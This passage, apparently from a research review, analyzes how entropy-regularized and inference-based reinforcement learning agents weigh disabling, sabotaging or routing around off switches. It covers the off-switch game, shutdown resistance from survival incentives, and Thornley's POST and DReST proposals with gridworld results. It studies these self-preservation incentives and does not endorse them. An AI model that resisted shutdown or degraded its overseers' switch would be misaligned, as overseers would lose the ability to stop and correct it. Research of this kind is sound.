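The altered reward affects the agent's incentives even if the guarantee is empty. Suppose a ten-step task normally gives a reward of 1 per step. After the first step, there is a 50% chance that an overseer interrupts the agent, which lowers the reward for the remaining nine steps. The agent can disable the interruption in advance without penalty, and its action entropy is the same whether or not it does.

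If the later rewards fall to 0.01, an interruption reduces the altered reward by 9 × (1/10) × log(1/0.01), or 4.14. The expected loss is half of that, or 2.07. But leaving the interruption in place also makes the next state uncertain, which adds a transition-entropy bonus of log 2, or about 0.69.

| Reward per step after an interruption | Expected loss | Transition-entropy gain | Chance of disabling at τ = 1 |
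|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.07 | 0.69 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 41% |

The altered reward favors disabling a severe interruption and keeping a mild one, and it favors neither choice when the later rewards fall to about 0.21. With the ordinary reward, the same softmax agent would disable the severe interruption 99% of the time and the mild one 90% of the time, so in this example the altered reward makes the agent more tolerant of interruptions.

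But this tolerance depends on the off switch being unreliable. An interruption that is certain to work earns no transition entropy, so the agent loses by leaving it in place. In the milder case, the agent prefers to disable any interruption that works more than about 80% of the time. And if shutdown brings a reward of zero, the logarithm of that reward is negative infinity, so the agent would accept any finite loss to avoid any chance of shutdown.

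A designer might also leave out the transition-entropy term. Eysenbach and Levine say this is possible when every state is equally unpredictable, but an interruption that can happen at only one step breaks this condition. Without the term, the agent would prefer to disable the interruption in both cases.

### Tests with obstacles and other surprises

Experiments give better evidence of robustness than the theorem does. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, with an entropy coefficient of either 0.01 or a negligible 0.00001. They then put three blocks across the puck's usual path. Over 100 test episodes, the agent trained with the higher coefficient often pushed the puck around the blocks, while the other agent almost always hit them.

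In further tests, they varied the kind of surprise:

- They moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Agents with every entropy coefficient did well without this disturbance, but only the agent with the largest coefficient coped with big shifts.
- They trained agents to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the worst direction in which to move the hole. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters, only the entropy-regularized agent still succeeded, and at larger distances neither did.
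- They trained an agent to cross an area with costly zones, then added an L-shaped barrier. The entropy-regularized agent moved predictably near the zones and more randomly afterwards, and it often got around the barrier. Adding noise to an ordinary agent also got it around, but it then strayed into the costly zones.

These tests used ordinary task rewards, so they don't directly test the theorem about changed dynamics. A test of changed rewards on four control tasks is less informative. The entropy-regularized agent did best on the worst-case reward, r − log π(a|s), but the average of this is reward plus entropy, the objective the agent had trained on.

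*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) provides a more independent test. The experimenters trained SAC agents on a deliberately distorted reward and scored them on the true one. In a simulated running task, some entropy regularization gave better results than none, but too much made the results worse.

A gate that an overseer closes in front of a robot is an obstacle to the robot, as the blocks were to the robot arm. The arm had never seen the blocks and had no incentive to defeat them, but it got past them because it had learned several routes and still used them all. An entropy-regularized agent could get past a gate in the same way, so overseers who rely on barriers should also test them against the agent's less common routes.

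Action entropy may not provide much of this ability. Ashlag and colleagues argue that it mostly spreads an agent's movements around a single main route, while state entropy, a bonus for visiting many states, makes the agent use different routes. They trained agents in an empty grid and then blocked part of it with a large wall. Agents with state entropy reached the goal substantially more often than agents with action entropy alone, and the same happened when a wall blocked the robot arm. When small obstacles were scattered evenly over the grid, action entropy had a slight advantage. A large wall is therefore more likely to stop an agent with ordinary entropy regularization than one with state entropy.

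Developers could easily miss this difference. The benefit of state entropy depended on how many practice episodes the algorithm used to estimate that entropy, and the benefit could disappear with only four. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so only tests with barriers would show how well an agent gets around them.

### Making the off switch the thing to protect

Massiani and colleagues distinguish a robust return from a robust safety constraint. An agent with a robust constraint keeps avoiding certain failure states when its actions become noisier, even if its return falls. A designer could use this to protect an off switch by making "the switch is broken" a failure state. The agent would then tend to avoid situations where a random movement might break the switch.

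They also prove that a penalty can approximate such a constraint. Above some finite penalty, the agent's most likely action is the same as if it were unable to enter a failure state. When the agent samples its actions, no finite penalty reduces the chance of failure to zero, but a large enough one makes that chance as small as the designer likes.

This is a promising way to discourage accidental damage, but it relies on an entropy reward, so the designer would also have to deal with the survival incentive.

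### Where maximum-entropy training fails

Other results limit how much robustness to expect. Ashlag and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus can never exactly reproduce the worst-case return over a set of changed dynamics. If every action earns the same reward, changing the dynamics cannot affect the return, but the entropy bonus still changes it. Eysenbach and Levine's result is consistent with this because a lower bound does not have to be exact.

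Ashlag and colleagues also consider an agent's average return in its worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of episodes. They show that at any temperature above zero, entropy regularization can lower this average by an arbitrarily large amount in some environments. The entropy term doesn't favor routes with predictable results. This matters for shutdown because a rare failure can be the most important one.

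A related failure occurs when a task needs precision. In the small task from *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* where SAC chose the bad state, the agent earns 1 in the good state if its action falls within a specific tenth of its range, and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, every action loses 1. At τ = 1, the good state has a soft value of about −0.6 and the bad one about −0.3, because the bad state lets the agent act freely. The paper proves that adding states like these to any environment with continuous actions can give the entropy-regularized agent any policy at a chosen state, without changing what an ordinary optimal agent would do.

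The same paper compares SAC with PPO on realistic control tasks. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better on three other tasks, including getting around a wall. It learned quickly with a simplified model of the quadrotor but always failed with a realistic one. Ignoring entropy wherever it distorted the values too much mostly fixed SAC's performance on the vehicle and the quadrotor.

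Stopping safely can also require precision. A drone that receives a shutdown command in the air has to land first, and an agent that avoids states with few good actions could land badly even if it has no incentive to avoid shutdown.

### Does robustness to rewards amount to doubt about them?

The hopeful argument is that designers often specify rewards wrongly, and an agent that knew this would have a reason to let people correct it. Entropy regularization prepares an agent for a range of rewards, so perhaps it also makes the agent more willing to accept correction.

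Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper offers some support. They consider an agent that has to repeat a task until it succeeds but doesn't know what counts as success. In their illustration, a cookie is in one of two jars. The agent's policy is fixed, so if it always opens the same jar, it may never find the cookie. They prove that the agent minimizes the expected number of attempts by choosing each option with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. An entropy-regularized agent does this if its reward is half the logarithm of that chance.

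Suppose the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8. An agent with a fixed policy does best by opening the left jar two thirds of the time, and it needs 1.8 attempts on average. An agent that remembers its first attempt needs only 1.2 on average, because it opens the other jar next. An agent that can ask someone who knows needs only one attempt. Randomness helps the first agent because it can neither remember nor ask, and the entropy term does not make asking more attractive.

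*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) describes a regularized agent as implicitly hedging against changes to its reward. In the robustness theorems, an adversary chooses these changes to hurt the agent's current policy, so they carry no information about what people want. Hedging against them gives the agent no reason to treat a press of the off switch as evidence that it has made a mistake.

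In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calls an agent's goal settled if the agent expects an override to teach it nothing about the goal and to correct none of its own errors. He argues that for most such goals, the possibility of an override only lowers the chance of success, so the agent gains by making overrides less likely. Even an agent with the goal of promoting human welfare, which rules out harming people, could still persuade them never to use their veto. Clark assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, which fits a softmax agent only roughly. But an agent with a fixed reward and an entropy bonus still has a settled goal, so the bonus does not give it a reason to defer.

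### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* shows that uncertainty about an action's value to a human does give an agent a reason to defer. In the game, a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human doesn't know how much an action is worth to them. It can act immediately and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

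Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and the human knows which. The robot's options have these values:

- Act: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2
- Defer: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- Switch off: 0

The robot does best by deferring, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. *The Off-Switch Game* proves that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

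The result depends on the human's information. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 0.1, less than acting. An ordinary reward maximizer that is uncertain about the reward but can't learn more about it behaves as if the average reward were the true one.

Entropy regularization weakens the deference that the game produces:

| Temperature | Defer | Act | Switch off |
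|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 45% | 30% | 25% |

At τ = 1, a robot that wrongly treats the human as a random switch would still defer 33% of the time. Accounting for what the human knows raises that rate only to 45%. A designer who wants to use this kind of uncertainty should therefore keep the temperature well below 0.4, the gap in value between deferring and acting.

### Irrational humans

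One objection to the game is that people make mistakes. If the human in the example makes the right decision with probability h, deferring is worth 0.6h − 0.4(1 − h), or h − 0.4. This is more than the 0.2 from acting only if h is above 0.6. In general, when an action is worth either +1 or −1 and is more likely to be good, deferring is better only if the human is right more often than the robot would be by acting. A robot that is 95% sure an action is good will bypass anyone who is right less than 95% of the time.

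*The Off-Switch Game* gives a more general version for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is

σ² E[h′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where U is the action's value, h′(U) is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with that value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A more uncertain robot has more reason to defer, and one with a strong opinion has less.

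One reply is that a sensible robot should behave this way. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. The reply is reasonable in that case, but it requires the robot to judge whether its overseer is competent. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down when told to, and an agent that first decides whether the person is reliable enough does not meet that standard.

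Designers could make the robot less sure of itself, but if it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, it defers when it should act and is less useful. This loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The robot also has less incentive to defer if it has another way to learn the action's value, because it could disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

### Wrong priors

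A more serious objection is that the robot may be wrong about which rewards are possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's true value. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot reads the −50 as 54. The faulty robot then takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because it thinks that action is better either way.

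A harmful action by a faulty robot happens 5% of the time and lowers the expected outcome by 2.5. The human can gain at most 2, so the robot does more harm than good on average. An ordinary shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

Entropy regularization does not protect against an error this large. The faulty robot expects 28 from the risky action and 1 from the safe one, so at τ = 1 it would take the safe action about once in 500 billion choices. Its robustness to changed rewards doesn't help either. For the guarantee to cover the true reward, the adversary would have to be able to lower the risky action's value by 104, which takes a budget about 103 larger than the undisturbed reward needs. The guaranteed return falls by one for every unit of budget, so the guarantee would be worthless.

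Supporters of the off-switch approach can reply that the robot should also have doubts about its own programming. This is right in principle, but the designers would have to foresee every important way the robot could be wrong, and people need an off switch most when the designers have failed to do that.

A simpler remedy is to program the robot to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. In the same example, the human can then tell the robot to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys, which brings the expected outcome to 0.9. The robot also no longer chooses by softmax whether to comply, so the temperature can't affect compliance. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal without passing through a state where the command works, it will take that route. The designers still have to make avoiding the off switch unattractive or impossible.

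## What the link to probabilistic inference says about interruptions

The robustness theorems assume an adversary. Another theory derives entropy-regularized reinforcement learning from the rules of probability, and its uncorrected form produces an agent that plans as if random events will turn out in its favor. This agent tolerates an unreliable off switch because it expects the switch to fail. Practical algorithms such as soft Q-learning use a corrected version of the theory that removes this optimism, so their agents lose that reason to tolerate the switch.

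### Planning by assuming success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the theory, whose usual name is control as inference. It turns a reward function into a policy in three steps:

1. Give every time step an imaginary yes-or-no variable called optimality, which is true with probability exp(r/τ). Higher rewards make it more likely to be true.
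2. Assume that this variable is true at every step, and use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) then is. The answer is proportional to the trajectory's probability under the environment's dynamics, multiplied by exp(total reward/τ).
3. Read off the probability of each action in each state. These probabilities are the policy.

If every action has a single certain result, this gives exactly the softmax policy of soft Q-learning.

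A probability can't exceed 1, so the first step requires every reward to be zero or less. Levine notes that a designer can ensure this by subtracting the highest reward from all of them. Like the constant that separates a KL penalty from an entropy bonus, this subtraction matters if a shutdown can end the episode early. A robot that would have earned 1 per step for ten more steps now earns 0 whether it keeps running or not, so it no longer loses reward by being shut down. Levine also gives a version with unnormalized weights, which doesn't need the subtraction.

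### Why the agent expects to be lucky

Someone who hears that a gambler came home rich will infer that the gambler had good luck. In the same way, assuming success changes the agent's beliefs about its environment as well as its choice of actions. When results are uncertain, the Q-value becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + τ log E[ exp(V(s′)/τ) ]

One very good outcome can dominate this formula even if other likely outcomes are terrible. Levine warns that the agent may therefore take extreme risks for some chance of a high reward.

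Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which would lower its return by 10. It can disable the off switch first, which lowers its return by c. The temperature is 1. The interruption is part of the environment, so Q-learning's protection against overrides doesn't apply.

Leaving the switch alone has an average value of −5. Under exact inference, its value is log(0.5 + 0.5e⁻¹⁰), or about −0.69, so the agent gains by disabling the switch only if c is below 0.69. The agent plans as if the chance of an interruption were about 1 in 22,000.

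The same formula appears in earlier work where the optimism is justified. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009), which builds on work by Todorov, studies agents that can choose the transition probabilities themselves. The agent receives a penalty equal to the KL divergence of its chosen probabilities from those the system would have if left alone. In the corridor, it would accept a penalty of 0.69 and actually reduce the chance of an interruption from 50% to 1 in 22,000. An agent with this power is very good at resisting interruption, but the exact-inference agent only plans as if it had the power, so it still gets interrupted half the time.

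### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine corrects the optimism with variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution with the closest match from a simpler family. Here every distribution in the family keeps the environment's true transition probabilities, so only the policy can vary. The closest match maximizes expected reward plus entropy, and the Q-value returns to its standard form, r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] without discounting.

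Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had already developed an approach that accounts for the order in which an agent receives information. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes causal entropy as an earlier attempt to fix the same optimism.

Eysenbach and Levine object in their 2019 paper that if the theory works only after this restriction, the probability of success was perhaps never the right thing to maximize. This is a good reason not to use the link to probabilistic inference to justify entropy regularization. The objection doesn't apply to the algorithms themselves, because they have a clear objective without that link.

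### Three attitudes to the same off switch

Economists describe an agent's attitude to risk with the entropic risk measure, which *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) defines for a random return X as

ρ(X) = −(1/β) log E[ exp(−βX) ]

A positive β makes the agent risk-averse and a negative β makes it risk-seeking. As β approaches zero, the measure becomes the ordinary average. Exact inference at a temperature of 1 corresponds to β = −1. The table gives the highest cost at which each agent still gains by disabling the switch, with β = 1 for the risk-averse agent:

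| Chance of interruption | Averaging | Exact inference | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 0.69 | 9.31 |
| 99% | 9.90 | 4.60 | 9.99 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Soft Q-learning and SAC average over what the environment does, so they belong in the averaging column. If disabling the switch reduces reward by 3 and the chance of interruption is 50%, a softmax agent that averages disables it 88% of the time, compared with 9% for the exact-inference agent and 99.8% for the risk-averse agent. All three can be derived as forms of inference, so we can't tell from the label "inference" whether a method makes an agent resist interruption.

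The same figures apply if an interruption would benefit the agent, say by 10 units of reward. At a 50% chance of interruption, the averaging agent would give up as much as 5 units to make it certain, and the exact-inference agent only 0.69. Optimism therefore weakens the incentive to cause an interruption that might not happen, as well as the incentive to prevent one.

But optimism also gives the agent a strong incentive to make a reliable switch slightly unreliable. The exact-inference agent would give up as much as 5.40 in reward to reduce the chance of a harmful interruption from 100% to 99%, because it could then count on the 1% chance of not being interrupted. The averaging agent would give up only 0.10. Overseers want an off switch that always works, and the optimistic agent is the most likely of the three to attempt partial sabotage of such a switch.

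Under exact inference, temperature sets the agent's attitude to risk as well as its randomness. At a 50% chance of interruption, the exact-inference agent's threshold rises from 0.07 at τ = 0.1 to 0.69 at τ = 1 and 3.80 at τ = 10. The averaging agent's threshold is 5 at every temperature.

### The price of optimism

An agent that gives little weight to possible interruptions will do the same with accidents. Suppose the risk on the dangerous route is a collision instead of an interruption. The collision happens half the time and has a penalty of 10, while a detour has a penalty of c = 3. The exact-inference agent takes the dangerous route 91% of the time and has an average return of −4.8. The averaging agent usually takes the detour and has an average return of −3.2. If the collision penalty were 1,000, the exact-inference agent would still take the dangerous route 91% of the time.

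Some modern methods make this mistake without using entropy regularization. The Decision Transformer is a neural network that learns from recorded episodes to predict the action that goes with a given return. Users then request a high return, which amounts to assuming success. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested it in a simple simulation where a car follows another that brakes hard half the time. When they requested the highest return in the data, the car crashed every time the one in front braked. Their own method, which plans for the worst response it predicts from other vehicles, never crashed.

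Their more realistic driving tests give weaker evidence. In an unfamiliar simulated town, the Decision Transformer with the highest target return completed 92% of routes, compared with 95% for simple imitation of the recorded driving, but its results varied a lot between training runs. On a harder set of routes, it scored better than imitation.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that, with unlimited data, this kind of conditioning can reliably reach a target only if assuming the target leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. In their gambling example, one action always earns 1 and another sometimes earns 1 but averages −2.5. A model conditioned on a return of 1 gambles a third of the time, however much data it has. They solved the task by grouping episodes according to the agent's behavior and conditioning on each group's average return.

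In the corridor example, these remedies would make the agent disable the switch. Suppose the recorded episodes have returns of 0 for walking through without an interruption, −10 for being interrupted and −3 for disabling the switch first. A model conditioned on a return of 0 always leaves the switch alone. Conditioning on average returns favors disabling it, because leaving it alone returns −5 on average. Villaflor and colleagues' worst-case planning favors disabling even more strongly, because it compares −3 with the −10 for being interrupted. Developers who fix this optimism to prevent accidents should therefore test again for interference with the off switch.

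A designer could instead make the agent optimistic about interruptions alone and average over everything else, but the program would then need to label interruptions correctly. A program that can do this could also treat them as overrides. With overrides, Q-learning would ignore interruptions completely, however reliable they are, whereas the optimistic agent still has a threshold of 4.60 when interruptions are 99% likely.

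### Risk-averse soft actor-critic

*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) puts all three agents into a single family by replacing the KL divergence in Levine's derivation with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable parameter. The paper's version of this parameter, η, gives exact inference as it approaches −1, standard entropy regularization as it approaches 0, and risk-averse agents when it is positive. For small η, the agent minimizes the average of a cost that includes the entropy term, plus η/2 times that cost's variance.

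They also prove that if the environment is deterministic, the entropy-regularized policy is optimal for every η. This isn't obvious, because the agent's random actions make its future uncertain even when the environment is deterministic. Because of this result, all three agents have the same threshold in the bottom row of the table, and raising the temperature doesn't by itself make an agent more or less averse to risk in such an environment.

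Ito and Kashima turned the theory into a modified SAC and trained it to balance a pendulum. They then made the pendulum up to 50% longer without retraining. Policies with a larger η lost less performance, and at η = 0.02 the spread of costs hardly changed, while ordinary SAC sometimes did very badly. They tested only one policy for each setting, so the evidence is thin, but it fits the idea that risk aversion helps with unexpected changes. The corridor calculation suggests that the same setting would make an agent more inclined to disable an unreliable off switch.

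Training failed when η was above 0.03 or below −0.03, because the algorithm computes exponentials of its value estimates. The usable range depends on the scale of the costs. If the same limit held in the corridor, η could raise the threshold at a 50% chance of interruption only from 5 to 5.4, so the effect on corrigibility would be small. That may change as the algorithms improve. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) adds mechanisms to stabilize this kind of training, and *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) extends the theory to systems that change continuously.

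### Uncertainty that the agent could resolve

Unlike the corridor agent, which knows the odds of an interruption, a learning agent may not know what the off switch does. A separate criticism of control as inference is that it doesn't account for this kind of ignorance. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) illustrates the problem with an agent that has many actions. One is known to earn 1, one earns either always 2 or always −2, with equal probability, and the rest earn slightly less than 1. Trying the uncertain action once reveals which case is true, so a sensible agent does this early. Soft Q-learning values that action at its average of 0 and usually picks something else. The reward it loses grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

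K-learning applies the exponential average to the agent's uncertainty about its own Q-values. Suppose leaving the off switch alone is worth 1, and disabling it is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2. At a temperature of 1, soft Q-learning uses the average value of disabling the switch, which is 0, and disables it 27% of the time. K-learning values disabling it at 1.33 and does so 58% of the time. The corridor agent left the switch alone because it was optimistic about its luck, whereas a K-learning agent is optimistic about actions whose value it doesn't know, so it tries disabling the switch to see what happens.

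The difference is much larger when a discovery takes many steps. O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent finds the reward only by moving right at every step, with a small penalty each time. Soft Q-learning's learning time grew exponentially with the size of the grid, while K-learning still performed well on large grids. Neural network versions of both methods gave similar results. Poor exploration can therefore protect an off switch by accident. If disabling the switch required 20 correct moves in a row, an agent that chose between two moves at random would need about a million attempts to find the sequence.

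Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, explain why soft Q-learning tends to abandon long plans. In their example, a chain of states ends in a reward of either 1 or −1, and the agent can leave at any point. Soft Q-learning leaves half the time at every step, although going only part of the way is never the best plan. An agent that correctly infers which action is best, given that it was right to come this far, continues to the end. Their algorithm, VAPOR, approximates this inference and reaches the end in the first episode. An agent that explores this way would either never start a long act of sabotage or finish it, so developers who adopt such methods lose the accidental protection of an agent that tends to quit partway.

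### Drawing a policy instead of an action

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) applies inference to whole policies. It assigns each deterministic policy a probability proportional to exp(expected return), so it averages over random outcomes, as soft Q-learning does. The two methods give the same probabilities for a single decision, but they differ when the agent can return to the same state.

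In Tolpin's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first ends the episode with a reward of 1. The second earns nothing and returns the agent to the same choice with probability ρ. Under Tolpin's method, the agent chooses the first action 73% of the time, whatever ρ is. An agent with an entropy reward also chooses it 73% of the time if ρ = 0, but only 22% of the time if ρ = 0.9, because it can earn more entropy reward by continuing. If the first action represents accepting a shutdown, Tolpin's method removes the incentive to survive that comes from the entropy reward.

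Drawing a policy once and keeping it for the whole episode can also make an agent less likely to disable its switch by accident. Suppose disabling the switch lowers the return by 1 and the agent passes the switch ten times. A softmax agent that disables it with probability 27% on each pass has a 96% chance of doing so at least once. An agent that draws a single policy has a 27% chance over the whole episode. But if that policy refuses a shutdown request, the agent will refuse every time it gets the same request in the same state, so overseers gain nothing by asking again.

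## Training agents to randomize over when they shut down

The methods covered so far randomize an agent's actions or, in Tolpin's case, its choice of policy. Developers could also train an agent to randomize how long it runs before it shuts down. Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent trained this way would have no reason to resist shutdown. His proposal is the most direct attempt so far to make agents corrigible through randomness.

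### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), which has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

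Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short trajectory or a coin worth 4 in a long one. A POST agent picks a length at random and then always collects the most valuable coin available at that length.

This goes further than utility indifference, where a small bonus for one outcome breaks the tie. A POST agent would still pick a length at random if the second coin were worth 100, so no single utility function can describe its choices. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that the main theorems predicting shutdown resistance all assume an agent that can rank every pair of outcomes. Those theorems therefore don't apply to a POST agent.

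### Why a POST agent would not pay to stay on

Thornley argues that a POST agent need not resist shutdown half the time, because POST doesn't require it to choose randomly between resisting and allowing shutdown. On this argument, actions outside simple test worlds rarely determine the length of a trajectory. They only change the odds, and a competent agent gives every possible length some chance whatever it does. Resisting and allowing shutdown therefore lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities.

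Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. In his example, an ice cream shop picks each customer's free flavor by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavors won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. In the same way, an agent with no preference among trajectory lengths won't give anything up to make a long trajectory more likely.

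He applies this to an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. A POST agent compares the options one length at a time, and resisting loses a paperclip at either length, so it always allows shutdown. Thornley proves that a POST agent allows shutdown whenever each way of resisting has an alternative that allows shutdown, is at least as good at every length and is better at one. He thinks this condition is almost always met, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal.

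Comparing options case by case can go wrong if the choice affects which case occurs. Thornley discusses an example in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether the owner returns to an intact windshield or a smashed one, they would rather have kept the $10, but paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley replies that the owner's only reason to pay is that they prefer an intact windshield, whereas a POST agent does not prefer a long trajectory to a short one. This reply is sound if training removes that preference.

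### Noise is different from a lack of preference

A softmax agent also chooses at random, so by the behavioral definition it has no preferences. But it would still give up some value to change the odds. Suppose a long trajectory is worth 10 to it and a short one 9. At τ = 1, it picks the long one 73% of the time. Now suppose it can either accept a 10% chance of the long trajectory or give up 0.1 in value to raise that chance to 90%. The first option is worth 9.1 and the second 9.8, so it picks the second 67% of the time. The ice cream argument fails for this agent because it values the long trajectory more, even though it chooses at random.

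Thornley expects training to teach agents that choose at random between options not to spend resources on getting a particular one. If a coffee-fetching agent picks at random between two identical cups, its user probably doesn't mind which one it brings, but would mind if it bribed the barista to hand over the one on the right. Training would therefore teach the agent not to offer the bribe. This is plausible if the agent randomizes because its user has no preference. But an entropy bonus makes the agent randomize even when the user prefers one option, so its random choices are much weaker evidence of what the user would want it to spend resources on.

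Entropy also makes a POST agent more likely to resist shutdown, just as it weakens the incentive to accept updates under the corrigibility transformation. Suppose the agent gives both lengths equal weight in the paperclip example, so allowing shutdown is worth 2 and resisting is worth 1. With softmax choice at τ = 1, it would still resist 27% of the time, and more often if the gap between the two values were smaller. The proposal therefore needs a lot of randomness over lengths but very little in the decision whether to resist.

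### Measuring neutrality and usefulness

Cullen and colleagues measure the two parts of POST separately. Let L be the length of the trajectory and C the total value of the coins the agent collects, with later coins discounted. Then

neutrality(π) = −Σₗ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

usefulness(π) = Σₗ Pr(L = l) × E[C | L = l] / (maximum possible E[C | L = l])

Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's distribution over lifetimes. With two possible lifetimes, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always picks the same one to 1 for an agent that picks each equally often. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the lifetime it chose.

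In the two-coin example, an agent that always takes the long trajectory and collects the better coin has a usefulness of 1 and a neutrality of 0. An agent that splits evenly between the long and short trajectories and collects the best coin each time scores 1 on both. If it instead always takes the coin worth 2, its usefulness falls to 0.75.

### The DReST reward

To train such agents, Cullen and colleagues use a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same small world many times in a row and can't remember earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns

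r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the coin's value by m, the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the length it chose. The best coin then earns 1 in a short trajectory and 1 in a long one, so longer trajectories have no built-in advantage.
2. Count a, the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose this length. Subtract (i − 1)/k, the number there would be if it had spread its choices evenly over the k available lengths.
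3. Multiply the reward by λ raised to this difference. Because λ is between 0 and 1, a length the agent has chosen too often earns less, and one it has neglected earns more.

Suppose λ = 0.9 and there are two lengths. In round 1, the agent takes the long trajectory, collects the best coin and earns 1. In round 2, the best coin earns 0.95 if the agent takes the long trajectory again and 1.05 if it takes the short one. An agent that remembered its earlier choices could balance the two lengths by following a fixed schedule. This agent can't remember them, so it has to randomize. The table gives the expected total over 32 rounds for an agent that always collects the best coin:

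| Chance of the long trajectory | Neutrality | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 15.9 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 22.9 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 32.7 |

An even split earns the most reward, as an earlier theorem cited by Cullen and colleagues proves in general. The incentive to randomize is strong for an agent that always picks the same length, but moving from a 70/30 split to an even one adds only 7% to the reward. Calculating m exactly would take a great deal of computation in some environments, but Cullen and colleagues note that a rough estimate is enough to keep the agent's choice of length substantially random, which is all that Thornley's argument requires.

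### Results in gridworlds

Cullen and colleagues tested DReST in gridworlds of up to five by five cells. Each contained coins, walls and a button that delayed shutdown by a set number of steps. They expanded their basic designs into 976 training worlds by rotating, reflecting and shifting them. The 200 test worlds came from designs the agents had never seen in any form. The researchers trained agents with PPO and A2C for 100 million steps, five times each, and compared DReST with a default reward equal to the value of the coins.

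| Agent | Entropy coefficient | Usefulness in training worlds | Usefulness in test worlds | Neutrality in test worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.015 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| A2C, default reward | 0 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, DReST | 0 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents learned to vary their lifetimes and still did so in new worlds. In a single world, a neutrality of 0.75 to 0.77 corresponds to choosing one lifetime about 78% of the time and the other about 22%. An average in that range can still include worlds where the agent nearly always picks the same lifetime.

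The agents trained to randomize were also more useful than the default agents in the test worlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomness kept them from overfitting to the training worlds, much as entropy regularization can. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it separately.

Neutrality generalized much worse to new worlds when the training worlds were less varied. In shorter runs with only the 34 basic designs, DReST agents had a neutrality of 0.85 (PPO) and 0.77 (A2C) in the training worlds, but 0.52 and 0.44 in the test worlds. With all 976 worlds, test neutrality in these shorter runs was 0.81 and 0.75. A developer who wants deployed agents to have random lifetimes would therefore need to train them in a wide range of situations.

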